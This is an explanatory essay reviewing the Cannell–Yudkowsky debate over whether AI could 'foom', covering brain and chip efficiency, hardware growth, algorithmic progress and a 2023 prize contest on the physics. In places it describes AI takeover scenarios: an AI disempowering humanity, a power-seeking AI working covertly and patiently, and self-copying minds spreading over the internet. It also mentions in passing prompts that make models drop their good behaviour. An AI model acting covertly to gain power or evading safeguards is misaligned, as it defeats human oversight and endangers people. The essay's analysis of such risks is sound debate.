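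Cannell said that a gigawatt could support 100 million human-level minds on future brain-like hardware, at 10 watts each. At his figure of 10 kilowatts for GPUs, the same power supports only 100,000. His argument therefore leaves room for a large gain even if nothing can beat the brain's energy efficiency. An AI that first reaches human level on GPUs could use better hardware to run a thousand times as many minds on the same power. Cannell thought such hardware would take enormous progress, but Habryka expected that progress within a few decades anyway.

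### The 2023 hardware figures, three years on

Habryka claimed that the output of a single power plant would be enough for an AI to disempower humanity. Cannell called this "wildly ridiculous". He wrote that a typical plant produces a gigawatt, which is enough for about a million GPUs and almost a hundred times the power of Frontier, then the largest official supercomputer. (Frontier draws a little over 20 megawatts, so the ratio is nearer fifty.) He said Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year, so building such a data centre would require Nvidia to grow tenfold and TSMC, which manufactures its chips, perhaps to double. He thought the data centre would probably cost more than $100 billion.

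Within days he raised his estimate of Nvidia's output to "a few 100k" GPUs a year in the follow-up post. He worked this out from the company's revenue of $27 billion and a price of about $27,000 per flagship GPU.

Nvidia then grew more than tenfold. Its data-centre revenue was $15 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, and $51 billion in the single quarter that ended in October 2025. That month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. He counted each package as two GPUs, so the comparable number is three million, each about two and a half times as fast as the chips Cannell had in mind. Plans for gigawatt data centres also became common. Huang put the price of one at $50 to $60 billion, and Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that several would reach that size during 2026.

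| | Cannell, April 2023 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-end Nvidia GPUs made per year | Under 100,000, then "a few 100k" | About 3 million packages |
| Gigawatt data centre | Needs Nvidia to grow tenfold | Several projected for 2026 |
| Price of a gigawatt data centre | Over $100 billion | $50–60 billion |
| Operations per day on the world's high-end GPUs | 10²⁶ | About 10²⁷ on Nvidia's alone |

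The last row adds the four million chips Nvidia had sold from the previous generation, Hopper. With all these GPUs, the first level above human would now take one day by Cannell's high estimate, instead of 12 days. A single one-gigawatt site could perform 10²⁶ operations a day, as many as Cannell attributed to every high-end GPU on Earth in 2023. This assumes that each Blackwell package uses 2.2 kilowatts with cooling, so that a gigawatt runs about 450,000 of them. An AI company with such a site wouldn't have to rent or hack other computers, or spread its training around the world.

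This growth took two to three years, which is consistent with Cannell's view that hardware can't multiply within a week. He said at the time that building more factories was slow and compatible with a smooth takeoff. He also argued that each year of growth without a foom makes a later one harder, because the rest of civilisation gets better AI too. But he had used the gigawatt data centre as an example of something absurdly out of reach, and he badly misjudged what was feasible in the near future.

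### Moore's law and the unmade bet

Cannell believed Moore's law was nearly over and cited Huang, who had declared it dead. As in his 2022 post, he saw much more room to shrink transistors than to cut their energy use. He now thought that about fifty times as many could fit in the same area, but that the energy needed to switch each one could fall by only about 60%. Engineers who packed in that many would have to leave many of them idle or pay for elaborate cooling.

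Habryka replied that buyers care about computing per dollar, which had been improving steadily. He offered to bet Cannell $1,000 at even odds that computing per dollar would double at least once every three years for the next six years. Cannell said he might accept once they had agreed on what counted as a flop, which GPUs to include and how to measure prices, but they never settled the terms.

When someone later asked what had happened to the bet, Cannell said his claim had been about transistor density, and that he expected computing per dollar to keep improving for a while even after Moore's law ended. He added that he probably should have taken a narrow version of the bet, because the price of Nvidia's next flagship, the H100, rose in proportion to its speed.

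He has a good case on density. The H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The Rubin GPU, announced for 2026, has two pieces, each about the same size as the H100's and with 168 billion transistors. Density has therefore roughly doubled in four years, while doubling every two years would have quadrupled it.

Habryka was probably right about computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that for AI chips it grows about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. The first Blackwell chips cost $30,000 to $40,000, according to Huang, and gave about one and a half to two times as much 16-bit computing per dollar as an H100. The gain is three to four times if each chip is judged on its fastest arithmetic, which is 4-bit for Blackwell and 8-bit for the H100. Because the gain depends on which arithmetic is counted, Cannell's request for a definition was sensible. The bet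 would have run until April 2029, and Habryka would win it if the recent trend continued.

### The risk Cannell still saw

In the comments, Cannell put the chance of doom at perhaps 5 to 10%, compared with more than 50% for Yudkowsky, but agreed that AI was the dominant risk to humanity. He also accepted that this difference didn't obviously call for very different policies. Two readers told him he should have said this at the start. The opening of the first post, read alone, could easily have made him seem like an optimist.

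He himself expects smooth but "crazy transformative" progress, with a singularity around 2048, roughly following a model by the economist David Roodman that extrapolates the long acceleration of economic growth. In his forecast, AI running in data centres first takes most of the better-paid intellectual jobs, while people stay useful for physical work. An AI that seeks power works covertly and can be patient because it doesn't age. He expects most people to die when they can no longer afford the technology that would keep them alive. One commenter agreed that this was plausible and asked why the method mattered so much if AI destroyed everyone in the end.

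The speed still matters because developers need time to test new AIs and act on what they find. Cannell's main hope for safety is to test them in simulations before release, much as governments now test nuclear weapons on computers. He admitted that the world didn't seem to be coordinating on any such standard.

### Would AI minds be humanlike?

Cannell's lower estimate of the risk of doom also depends on his view of what AI minds are like. Engineers can copy a neural network without seeing inside it by training a second network on its inputs and outputs, a technique called distillation. Cannell argues that training a language model on internet text distills human minds in the same way, because every sentence of that text passed through a human brain. He says he predicted that such models would share human quirks, and by 2023 he could point to examples. The models responded to flattery and,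 like most people, wrote poems more easily than they multiplied large numbers.

One critic objected that a language model learns to predict text, and that imitating human thought is only one way to do that. A model can reproduce human mistakes, the critic argued, without making them for the reasons humans do. Cannell replied that text encodes thought and that, given enough text, a network can fill in what the encoding leaves out, just as software can reconstruct a picture from a small fraction of its pixels.

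The best evidence in the thread came from a commenter who had trained a small language model to play chess by imitating sessions of the Python programming language. When a game was long or a move was unusual, the model made mistakes about where the pieces were, much as a careless person would. But the commenter also mentioned that strings of characters such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" made GPT models behave in ways no human does.

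A reader remarked that anyone who could duplicate themselves almost effortlessly and travel over the internet would soon think very differently, and this would apply even to a good copy of a human mind. The same reader argued that expressing human values is a skill a model can use without being bound by those values, and users kept finding prompts that made models drop their good behaviour. Cannell granted that his argument doesn't strongly imply that AI will be aligned with human values by default. He claimed only to have refuted Yudkowsky's argument that it will be unaligned by default.

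His argument was strongest when these models learned almost entirely from human writing. Since 2024, the leading companies have also trained them heavily by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding whatever reaches a correct answer rather than having the models imitate people.

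## How much room is there for better learning algorithms?

An AI that found a much better learning algorithm could immediately run it on the GPUs it already had, regardless of the physical limits on wires and synapses. Byrnes made this point in a 2022 comment on *Brain Efficiency*, listing better code, more training and more hardware as ways for a new AI to improve quickly. He left out better chips because he thinks of a hard takeoff as lasting days, weeks or at most months, and new chips take longer.

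By April 2023 the two sides nearly agreed on what their main disagreement was. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Habryka wrote that the bottlenecks were algorithms and GPU production, not energy. Cannell accepted that, once people agree that there is no easy route to nanotechnology, a fast takeoff depends mainly on "the amount of slack in software and scaling laws". (Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its training grows.) Wentworth thought Cannell's case was much weaker on software than on hardware. In a comment on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he wrote that the hardware argument had loopholes but was at least complete, whereas on software Cannell discussed human vision and then moved on to today's deep learning "for some reason".

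Yudkowsky's picture of an AI rewriting its own source code suits a hand-written program better than a neural network. A network's code is short, and its abilities lie in the billions of weights that training adjusts. Cannell pointed out that weights learned under one design are of little use in another, so an AI that wants a very different design needs a new training run. He expects human-level AI to need about as much training as a brain gets in 30 years, which he puts at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. His argument therefore holds only if no algorithm can learn as much with far less computation.

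### Ten to a hundred steps

People can recognise an object in 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. A group of neurons takes about 10 milliseconds to add up a few spikes and pass on the result, so recognition takes only ten to a hundred sequential steps. Cannell concludes that the brain's visual circuits have close to the minimum possible depth, or number of sequential steps. He extends this to the rest of the cortex because he thinks it is general-purpose. Regions that normally handle vision can learn to process sound if they receive signals from the ears.

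But a computation with few steps can still involve a lot of work, because a circuit can do an enormous amount at each step. Byrnes illustrated this with a programmer who has to calculate the sine of a number. With only two clock cycles, the programmer has to store a giant table of answers and look up the right one. With ten cycles, a much smaller table will do, and with 200 the programmer needs hardly any memory. Neurons are so slow that evolution could only use methods with few steps, so there may be more efficient methods that take more steps.

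ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, provides a rough check. It has 50 layers, which fits Cannell's range for the brain, and it labels photographs almost as accurately as a trained person. It needs about 4 billion multiplications per picture. If a tenth of the brain's synapses work on vision, at Cannell's rate they perform around 10¹² operations in a tenth of a second, about 250 times as many as ResNet-50. The visual system also follows movement, judges distance and guides the hands, and this extra work explains part of the difference. But the comparison supports Cannell only on the number of steps.

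Cannell argued to Byrnes that serial methods scale badly. Textbook analysis of algorithms ignores the time and energy needed to fetch data from memory, which grow with the size of the machine. He estimated that a machine ten centimetres square that executed one instruction at a time would manage only a few billion a second, while a fully parallel one could in theory do 10¹⁶ times as much. Byrnes imagined a big parallel processor with a small, fast serial one beside it, rather than a purely serial machine. The serial processor would handle the parts of thinking that the brain can do only clumsily. Language models that write and run short programs already work a little like this.

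### One learning algorithm or many modules?

Cannell's view of the brain's software goes back to his 2015 post *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. According to the universal learning hypothesis, the brain uses one powerful learning algorithm to learn language, physics, social life and everything else from experience. The rival view, Tooby and Cosmides's evolved modularity, is that the mind is made of special-purpose mechanisms.

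If the mind is modular, a good engineer might improve it enormously by tidying it up. If universal learning is right, the algorithm is fairly simple, researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s, and intelligence grows with the amount of computation used in training. Cannell attributes the modular view to Yudkowsky and thinks OpenAI refuted it by building larger GPT models that were much more capable.

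The attribution is fair for Yudkowsky's early work. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) draws on Tooby and Cosmides, describes a mind as many interdependent subsystems, and criticises researchers who looked for one simple principle behind it. The attribution fits his later views less well. In 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go with a simple design and no human games to learn from, he counted this as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI would advance through many separate tools. Cannell himself says Yudkowsky believes that evolution found a "core to generality" in humans, which is hard to reconcile with thinking the mind is nothing but modules.

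Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient doesn't depend on modularity, since a single general algorithm can be wasteful too. One reader asked Cannell why GPT's success ruled out an undiscovered, more efficient algorithm. Cannell agreed that one might exist, and said he didn't think current models were on the final scaling curve. But he thought the existence of such an algorithm became less likely as researchers explored more designs, especially since evolution had arrived at similar learning systems in several unrelated lineages.

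In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) takes a position between the two schools. He thinks learning algorithms explain the cortex, the cerebellum and most of the rest of the brain, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small mechanisms that genes specify directly. For example, a mouse has an innate detector for dark blobs that expand in the upper part of its view, which helps it escape from birds. These mechanisms have more to do with what an animal wants than with how quickly it learns, so Byrnes is close to Cannell on learning.

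### Did evolution and engineers find the best design?

Cannell argues that the brain's learning algorithm is near the best possible, mainly because artificial neural networks converge on similar solutions. When researchers train networks on natural images, the early layers learn to detect much the same simple patterns as the primary visual cortex. Networks with brain-like constraints also develop two separate processing streams, as the brain does. Cannell thinks evolution and engineering are such different searches that they would be unlikely to reach the same solution unless it was a good one.

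A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that this compares the brain with a rough copy of itself, so both could be orders of magnitude worse than some third design. Byrnes agreed that the resemblance was weak evidence against such a design. He also doubted that the two searches were independent, because the first neural networks borrowed their adjustable connections from neuroscience. He gave more weight to ideas that AI researchers developed before anyone found them in the brain, arguably including temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions of reward.

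Cannell also offers a mathematical argument, which treats learning as a search through possible models of the world. With a given amount of training computation C, a machine can test at most a proportional number of models. If good models are spread evenly through the space, its errors fall as a power of C:

error = (C₀/C)ᵃ,

where C₀ and a are constants. Deep learning follows curves of this kind, and Cannell infers that the brain does too, which would put both in the best broad class of learning machines. But the argument says nothing about the constants. An algorithm that cut C₀ a millionfold would follow the same kind of curve and reach every level of skill with a millionth of the computation.

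His last argument is that if the brain's hardware is close to optimal, its learning algorithm probably is too, because the same evolutionary process produced both over the same period. In the 2022 post, Byrnes accepts that future AI will probably learn much as the brain does, but he doesn't follow this inference. He asks why a completely different algorithm couldn't reach the same physical limits.

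### Von Neumann and long multiplication

People with very similar brains differ greatly in what they can do. One commenter argued that John von Neumann's example showed the human brain could be orders of magnitude more productive on the same energy. Another thought the range of human ability was much stronger evidence about the brain's software than any general faith in evolution.

Cannell replied that evolution maintains variety, and that the abilities modern society values can have drawbacks, such as a longer childhood. He added that people differ in their experiences as well as their brains, and that the effects of these differences multiply. The commenter answered that engineers can avoid most of the drawbacks that constrain evolution. Nobody in the thread measured the range of ability, and small differences in how fast people learn can produce large differences in achievement. Even so,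 a company that built an AI as able as von Neumann could run thousands of copies of it, so the top of the human range is a better starting point than the average for estimating AI ability.

Arithmetic is the clearest case of the brain's inefficiency. A processor can multiply two ten-digit numbers with one instruction, while a person working on paper needs a couple of hundred simple steps and perhaps five minutes. At 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, the brain performs 3 × 10¹⁶ operations in that time, or about 10¹⁴ for each step.

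In a footnote, Cannell concedes that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for recent tasks like this one. When a reader asked how many other tasks were like arithmetic, he answered that those tasks were traditional computer science, and that AGI means doing what the brain does efficiently. The reader objected that this makes the claim true by definition, and would imply that AGI had never been possible if someone found a program that did everything the brain does with a millionth of the computation. Cannell replied that we probably don't live in that world and that the burden of proof was on the reader.

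The concession matters because programming, chip design and AI research are also recent tasks. A fast takeoff would depend on the methods people learn for such work. *Brain Efficiency* leaves those methods out, and we can infer little about them from the efficiency of vision.

### Brains three times larger

In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Byrnes suggested simply making the brain's algorithm bigger. An AI with three times as many neurons as any human could hold a much more complicated thought in mind at once. A person has to break such a thought into pieces and consider them one by one, which makes it harder to notice connections between them.

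Cannell thought the brain was already too large for the amount of experience it learns from. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a language model makes the best use of its computation with about 20 tokens of training text per weight. By Cannell's figures, a brain gets about 10 billion moments of experience for 200 trillion synapses, or one for every 20,000. He would rather use extra computation on a smaller, faster network.

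Byrnes then argued that one human would be far better at science than a crowd of chimpanzees working together at great speed, even though Cannell regards the human brain as little more than a scaled-up ape brain. By the same logic, one enlarged brain might outdo any number of ordinary ones. Cannell answered that humans get roughly ten times as much training as chimpanzees, through a larger brain and a longer childhood, and that this was enough for language to appear, which let each person learn from earlier generations. He thinks such a leap happens only once, though still larger brains would gain skills and wisdom.

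His account of human history is plausible, but he has no evidence about minds larger than ours. If a tenfold increase in training produced a capability that no chimpanzee could have predicted, another tenfold increase might produce one that we can't predict.

### How much does a brain learn from its data?

Today's AI needs much more data than people do, which Cannell takes as a sign that AI researchers still have something to learn from the brain. He thinks the gap has nearly closed in vision. By 2021, a network could match a trained person at naming pictures after seeing about 100 labelled examples of each category. A person would need about a working week to go through the same pictures once, at about a second each.

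He thought AI had also caught up in Go, if one counts only games played. A professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training, and he calculated that DeepMind's AlphaZero had needed the same number. He based this on 100,000 training updates of about 4,000 positions each, which he gave as 4 million positions, but the product is 400 million. At his rate of 100 positions a game, AlphaZero needed about 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional. He acknowledged that people also learn more than AlphaZero from each move they imagine.

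The gap is widest in language. Cannell estimated that a GPT model would need a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as a person to reach human performance. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues gave the same range, noting that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. They had invited researchers to train models on no more than that. On the contest's language tests, the winning design beat some models trained on trillions of words, so much of the gap in grammar came from methods that researchers could improve.

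Needing more data doesn't necessarily mean needing more computation. Training a language model takes about

C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of weights in use and D the number of tokens. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is within Cannell's range for 30 years of a human brain. The brain runs a huge network on little data, while Kimi K2 runs a small network on a vast amount. The similar totals support his view that computation largely determines how much a system can learn. But an algorithm that combined a small network with the brain's economical use of data could train for a thousandth of the computation or less, and nobody has shown that such an algorithm is impossible.

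### Are ideas cheap?

In 2022 Cannell gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. He expected the algorithms to arrive soon after enough research groups had the necessary hardware, because he thought ideas were easy to come by but testing them took a lot of computation. But Byrnes wouldn't have been surprised if ten or twenty years passed between the arrival of sufficient hardware and the first human-level AI. He pointed to belief propagation, a method for reasoning about uncertain evidence. Judea Pearl published it in 1982, and Byrnes couldn't see why nobody had done so in 1962 or even 1922.

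If a good idea can go unnoticed for decades while hardware accumulates, its discovery could have a sudden effect. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends a version of the old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. He expects this from a new kind of AI that works more like the brain, not from language models. He guesses that it would take no more than 30 person-years of research to get from this AI's first impressive results to superintelligence.

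Byrnes therefore expects a foom even though he agrees with Cannell that the brain's learning algorithm is close to what successful AI will use. They disagree about how much of that algorithm deep learning already has. Byrnes thinks an important part is missing but won't say publicly what it is, in case that helps someone build it, so outsiders can't judge that part of the disagreement.

Cannell's own estimates allow for a jump of this kind. In 2022 he wrote that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, we could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month or less, for about $1 million. If the brain is efficient, that limits how far AI can surpass it, but AI could still catch up to it suddenly.

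### How fast have algorithms improved?

In 2023, one commenter accepted almost all of Cannell's assumptions about hardware but still expected superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI, mostly through better software. Cannell replied that essentially all recent progress had come from hardware, and that attempts to measure software progress were mostly wrong.

Epoch AI published the best-known attempt a year later, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Software had therefore contributed far more than Cannell allowed, though the paper found that growth in computation had contributed even more.

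*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, measured how much individual improvements had contributed to the gains by removing them from small models. Together, the tested improvements explained less than a tenfold gain, although earlier work had estimated the total at about 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation.

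This result supports Cannell's belief that ideas need hardware, since the decade's most important idea helps small models much less than large ones. It also shows that a single design change can account for most of ten years' progress, as Byrnes would expect.

The table uses Epoch AI's halving time of eight months to show how far ordinary progress is from a foom.

| Gain in efficiency | Time at Epoch AI's rate | Time at twice that rate | Speed-up needed to do it in a week |
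|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 120 times |
| 100 times | 4.4 years | 2.2 years | 230 times |
| 1 million times | 13 years | 6.6 years | 690 times |

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI has begun to accelerate its own development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence because it could speed up other developers, which suggests that the company doesn't think ideas are easy to come by.

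The third column of the table assumes a doubling, if algorithms have sped up as much as the models' overall performance. Although a doubling is a large change for an industry, it is small compared with the speed-ups in the last column.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

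Uneven abilities limit the overall speed-up. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f).

The speed-up is 1.9-fold when f is 46% and 4.8-fold when f is 79%. A 230-fold speed-up would require AI to do 99.6% of the work. These numbers are only illustrations, because the tasks people give to agents aren't a representative sample of all research, but they show how AI can do a large share of the work without causing anything like a foom.

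They also explain why the pace could change abruptly near the end, when little work is left for people. Suppose the next halving takes four months and each one after that takes half as long as the last. The whole infinite series would take eight months, and every halving after the fifth would fall within the last eight days. If each halving is harder to find than the last, progress could instead stay steady or slow down. We can't tell which will happen from a measurement taken while people still do much of the work.

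Experiments take time as well. Cannell expected training a leading model to keep taking months, however quickly an AI thought of improvements. An AI could test its ideas on small models, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small models are a poor guide to the changes that matter most at scale. An AI could make some improvements within days, such as better tools and better ways of dividing a problem among many agents, because they don't need a new training run.

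## How did the prize contest and other readers judge the physics?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel admired Cannell's analysis and thought it would be very important if true, but he couldn't tell whether it was. On 26 April 2023, he posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, which offered the prize for a spot check or a fuller review of any technical claim Cannell had made, in the 2022 post or elsewhere. Eligible topics included the Landauer limit, wires, cooling, memory, the end of Moore's law and the merits of different kinds of chip. Commenters could also argue about foom and doom in the thread, but those arguments wouldn't count towards the prize.

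He also said he wouldn't judge who was right. An entry would earn money if it engaged seriously with the technical claims and took the debate deeper. This rule suited a judge who couldn't check the physics himself, but it meant that winning a prize didn't prove anyone correct. The contest had no fixed deadline, and he asked DaemonicSigil how long a half-finished calculation would take so that it could be entered.

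At first he leaned towards Cannell. In a footnote to the announcement, he called DaemonicSigil's rebuttal a step in the right direction. But after reading Cannell's answer, he felt that the rebuttal had fallen back on the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might beat the limits, which he found unconvincing.

Cannell himself matched the $250 offered for finding his mistakes, and another reader pledged $75. Gietelink Oldenziel planned to divide the money among all the serious entries. He told one commenter that he would weight the shares by his guess at each entry's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a group adds to the result. In the end he paid four prizes of $150 each, with money from himself, Cannell and a reader named Eli Tyre.

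### The award

By 24 July, when he published *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the contest had drawn over a hundred detailed technical comments. He called his assessment a layman's and gave these reasons for the four prizes:

- Byrnes won for arguing patiently and with an open mind, and for his post about wires.
- DaemonicSigil won for the calculations and simulations of erasing a bit.
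- The physicist spxtr won for four comments, the last of which worked out the heat lost in a real coaxial cable.
- Ege Erdil won for pressing Cannell and his critics to say exactly where they disagreed, and for first suggesting the cable example.

Erdil had suggested that sending data down a long Ethernet cable might break Cannell's limit, but added, "I doubt that would actually work". spxtr then calculated the loss for a coaxial cable and found it was far below the limit.

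The prizes covered only part of what the contest had invited people to check.

| Claim within the contest's scope | Criticism that won a prize | Organiser's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a reliable bit | DaemonicSigil's | None stated |
| Energy lost in wires | Byrnes's, spxtr's and Erdil's | Tile model "likely invalid" |
| Size, heat and cooling | None | None stated |
| The brain's working memory compared with a computer's | None | None stated |
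| End of Moore's law, and GPUs compared with brain-like chips | None | None stated |

Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he hadn't known how far Cannell's views differed from those of academic physicists. He thought Cannell needed at least to describe the tile model in much more detail and submit it to peer review. He still considered many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important, without saying which, and expected them to keep shaping how he thought about future computers. He left readers to judge the rest.

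His one firm conclusion agrees with the evidence from real cables, so it doesn't depend on his grasp of the physics. Wentworth won no prize for his objections about cooling, even though Cannell had partly accepted them, and Yudkowsky won none for his comments about redundant ions.

Cannell had given his main reply a month earlier, in the comments on *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, where he withdrew the word "fundamental" and defended a trade-off between energy and space. He also offered a new example, kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along tracks inside cells. It uses about one molecule of ATP every few nanometres, which he considered close to the energy scale of his tiles. But he noted that kinesin carrying a long piece of DNA would move far more bits for the same energy, though slowly, which makes it a poor example of a minimum energy per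 bit.

The main objection to the award came from a reader who praised Byrnes's post and spxtr's comments but thought the winners had missed Cannell's deeper mistake, which was to compare synaptic operations with a computer's arithmetic. The reader also doubted that the physics mattered much, arguing that the hardware for superhuman AI very likely exists already. If someone built a 1,000-watt AI slightly smarter than any human, they or the AI could probably find a way to scale it up to 100,000 watts.

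Another reader replied that energy efficiency would affect who could build such an AI. If it needed at least 10,000 watts, governments might be able to control who made one, but they would have little hope of doing so if people could build one in their basements. The first reader answered that a powerful desktop computer draws about a kilowatt and a data-centre rack about ten, and that even a megawatt system could fit in a large industrial basement at moderate cost. The second reader conceded that the power requirement wouldn't stop companies, but still thought it might stop individuals.

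### Cannell's central claims

When Cannell matched the prize, he listed four claims that he called central. After a critic complained about the list, he relabelled those four as background and added two about brains and computers:

1. Computers consist of smaller computers, down to elements a few nanometres across, and nobody will be able to shrink those much further in practice.
2. At that scale, thermal noise means that fast, reliable computing needs well over the Landauer energy for each bit.
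3. A wire is a computer that only passes its input along. Reversible wiring, such as light, is too large or too slow for brains and chips to use.
4. Fully reversible computers are possible in theory, but they would be much larger or slower and very sensitive to noise.
5. The brain is close to the best trade-off between size, speed, heat and energy for a practical 10-watt computer.
6. Computers are approaching the same limits with a different kind of design, and have nearly finished shrinking.

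The critic had accepted the original four claims ("I basically buy all of these"), including the one about wires that the prizewinners later attacked, but thought they came nowhere near showing that a superintelligence won't foom. The critic wrote that the claims that mattered for judging the danger from AI were the weakest ones that the conclusion about foom needed, not the strongest.

Cannell answered that nobody could prove or disprove foom beyond doubt, so readers had to weigh probabilities. He thought his claims should lower the probability of foom because they suggested that the brain was efficient and made huge gains from nanotechnology or software less likely. Software gains were less likely, he argued, because evolution had optimised the brain's hardware and learning algorithms together.

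The critic pointed out that none of the four claims mentioned the brain, and asked Cannell to state what he was claiming about brains, nanotechnology and foom, with all the qualifications. The critic called his habit of moving between stronger and weaker claims "probably-well-intended-but-still-very-annoying". The two claims Cannell added helped, but the fifth covers only 10-watt machines, and neither mentions how fast AI might improve.

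Several other readers accepted much of the physics but rejected the conclusion. One had privately checked *Brain Efficiency* when it came out and found it "probably approximately right" given its assumptions. That reader thought the assumptions made the question fairly unimportant, because an AI could weigh tons and use megawatts. Another worried about a computer that used 10 kilowatts or 10 megawatts to do more than a person could, not one that matched a person on 10 watts.

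One of Cannell's employees disagreed with him about foom. The employee agreed that the brain was very energy-efficient, but thought a digital brain could send signals far faster than nerve fibres and grow new long-range connections, which an adult brain can't. The employee thought rapid self-improvement through software was possible and a risk to watch for.

The thread was divided over the physics, but many of those who agreed with Cannell about it still didn't accept his conclusions. An AI chip engineer shared his doubts about foom for a different reason. The engineer thought there weren't yet enough suitable chips for a superintelligence to outthink most of humanity.

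### Missing qualifiers

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil accused Cannell of a "motte and bailey", which means arguing for one claim but retreating to a safer one when challenged. According to DaemonicSigil, the safer position was the laws of thermodynamics, and the one harder to defend was a set of opinions about what engineers would find practical.

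Cannell replied that *Brain Efficiency* said several times that it was about conventional computers, and that repeating this whenever he used the word "computer" would be "super tedious". DaemonicSigil accepted this for the 2022 post, but thought a few words in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* would have made the claim's limits much clearer. This criticism seems right, since many people came to the argument through the later post.

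Other misunderstandings took several comments to clear up. One critic thought Cannell was claiming that GPUs were already almost as efficient as brains, and took this as a sign that his calculations were wrong. Cannell replied that just fetching the weights from memory would take a GPU about a hundred times the brain's power. The critic admitted misreading him.

A reader who had questioned Cannell in several threads blamed much of the trouble on how he presented his case. The reader said Cannell left out qualifiers, included tangents and didn't always show which of Yudkowsky's arguments he was answering. He also covered physics, learning algorithms, nanotechnology and alignment together, some in much more detail than others, and people wanted to debate all of them at once. The reader advised him to repost the efficiency argument separately, name the exact scenario it was meant to refute,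 and sort the counterarguments into central, supporting and tangential ones.

Cannell described *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* as a partial rewrite of the first post and a partial reply to DaemonicSigil. The post defines foom and concentrates on it, but by then the main physics debate was in the prize thread, where people were still arguing about all his technical claims.

### Tone and credentials

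Cannell had made expertise part of the argument from the opening of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he warned readers not to mistake Yudkowsky's writing talent for technical knowledge. He also said that he himself had more of the knowledge needed to judge these claims than most people do. On the half-a-million figure, he wrote that Yudkowsky was "just completely out of his depth".

Some of his readers argued the same way. The chip engineer said that Yudkowsky hadn't attended high school and apparently had never built anything. Byrnes listed his own credentials, including a physics doctorate and a transistor patent, in a footnote to *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He told readers to skip the footnote if they could judge the physics for themselves.

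Cannell could be just as blunt with his critics. When someone called DaemonicSigil's rebuttal a great post, Cannell replied that it was not, because DaemonicSigil hadn't read the sources and had misquoted him. DaemonicSigil offered to fix any misquotations Cannell could list. One commenter argued with Cannell at length about synapses but gave up after Cannell called one point "just nonsense" and suggested that the commenter hadn't spent the thousands of hours of reading needed to understand the subject.

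spxtr gave up too, though not for good. The physicist had begun by saying that an early section of *Brain Efficiency* contained a crucial mistake, and that the rest, which spxtr hadn't read, was presumably wrong as well. After several exchanges about wires, spxtr threatened to leave if Cannell ignored the argument again. Cannell said he didn't feel obliged to answer someone who wouldn't acknowledge that his model had made roughly correct predictions. spxtr called it a "crackpot theory" and left the argument, but later answered him again about cables.

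Gietelink Oldenziel told Cannell that spxtr was the second person to withdraw. He asked spxtr to continue, explaining that entrants could win the prize without convincing Cannell, and spxtr agreed to discuss the physics with other people. Erdil said he strongly disapproved of spxtr's attitude. He thought spxtr had called the model unphysical without showing why, and so couldn't blame Cannell for failing to answer.

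The criticism was fair when Erdil made it, but spxtr later produced the cable calculation. Another reader found it fairly convincing and said that posting it at the start would probably have saved everyone the argument. Byrnes described a similar problem in his own exchange with Cannell. Cannell argued from his tiles and Byrnes from the standard wire formulas, each trying to show that the other couldn't be right, and neither accepted the other's starting point. With a real cable, they could check both theories against the same example.

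### Who could check the claims?

Few readers could follow all of this. Gietelink Oldenziel had to ask Cannell to explain his abbreviations, and Erdil explained to him why a GPU's ratio of arithmetic to memory access matters. When someone asked spxtr whether it took a degree to see what was wrong with the tile model, spxtr recommended Shannon's original paper on communication. To understand the electronics, spxtr said, a reader would need a solid grasp of electromagnetism, the basics of solid-state physics and some quantum mechanics, and no single book covered everything.

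Even some people with the right background had not read the sources closely. Yudkowsky had only skimmed *Brain Efficiency*, and DaemonicSigil had read part of one of the papers Cannell cited for his bit energies. The commenter who went through the papers on tiles concluded that Cannell had misread them, but only in June, two months after the argument began.

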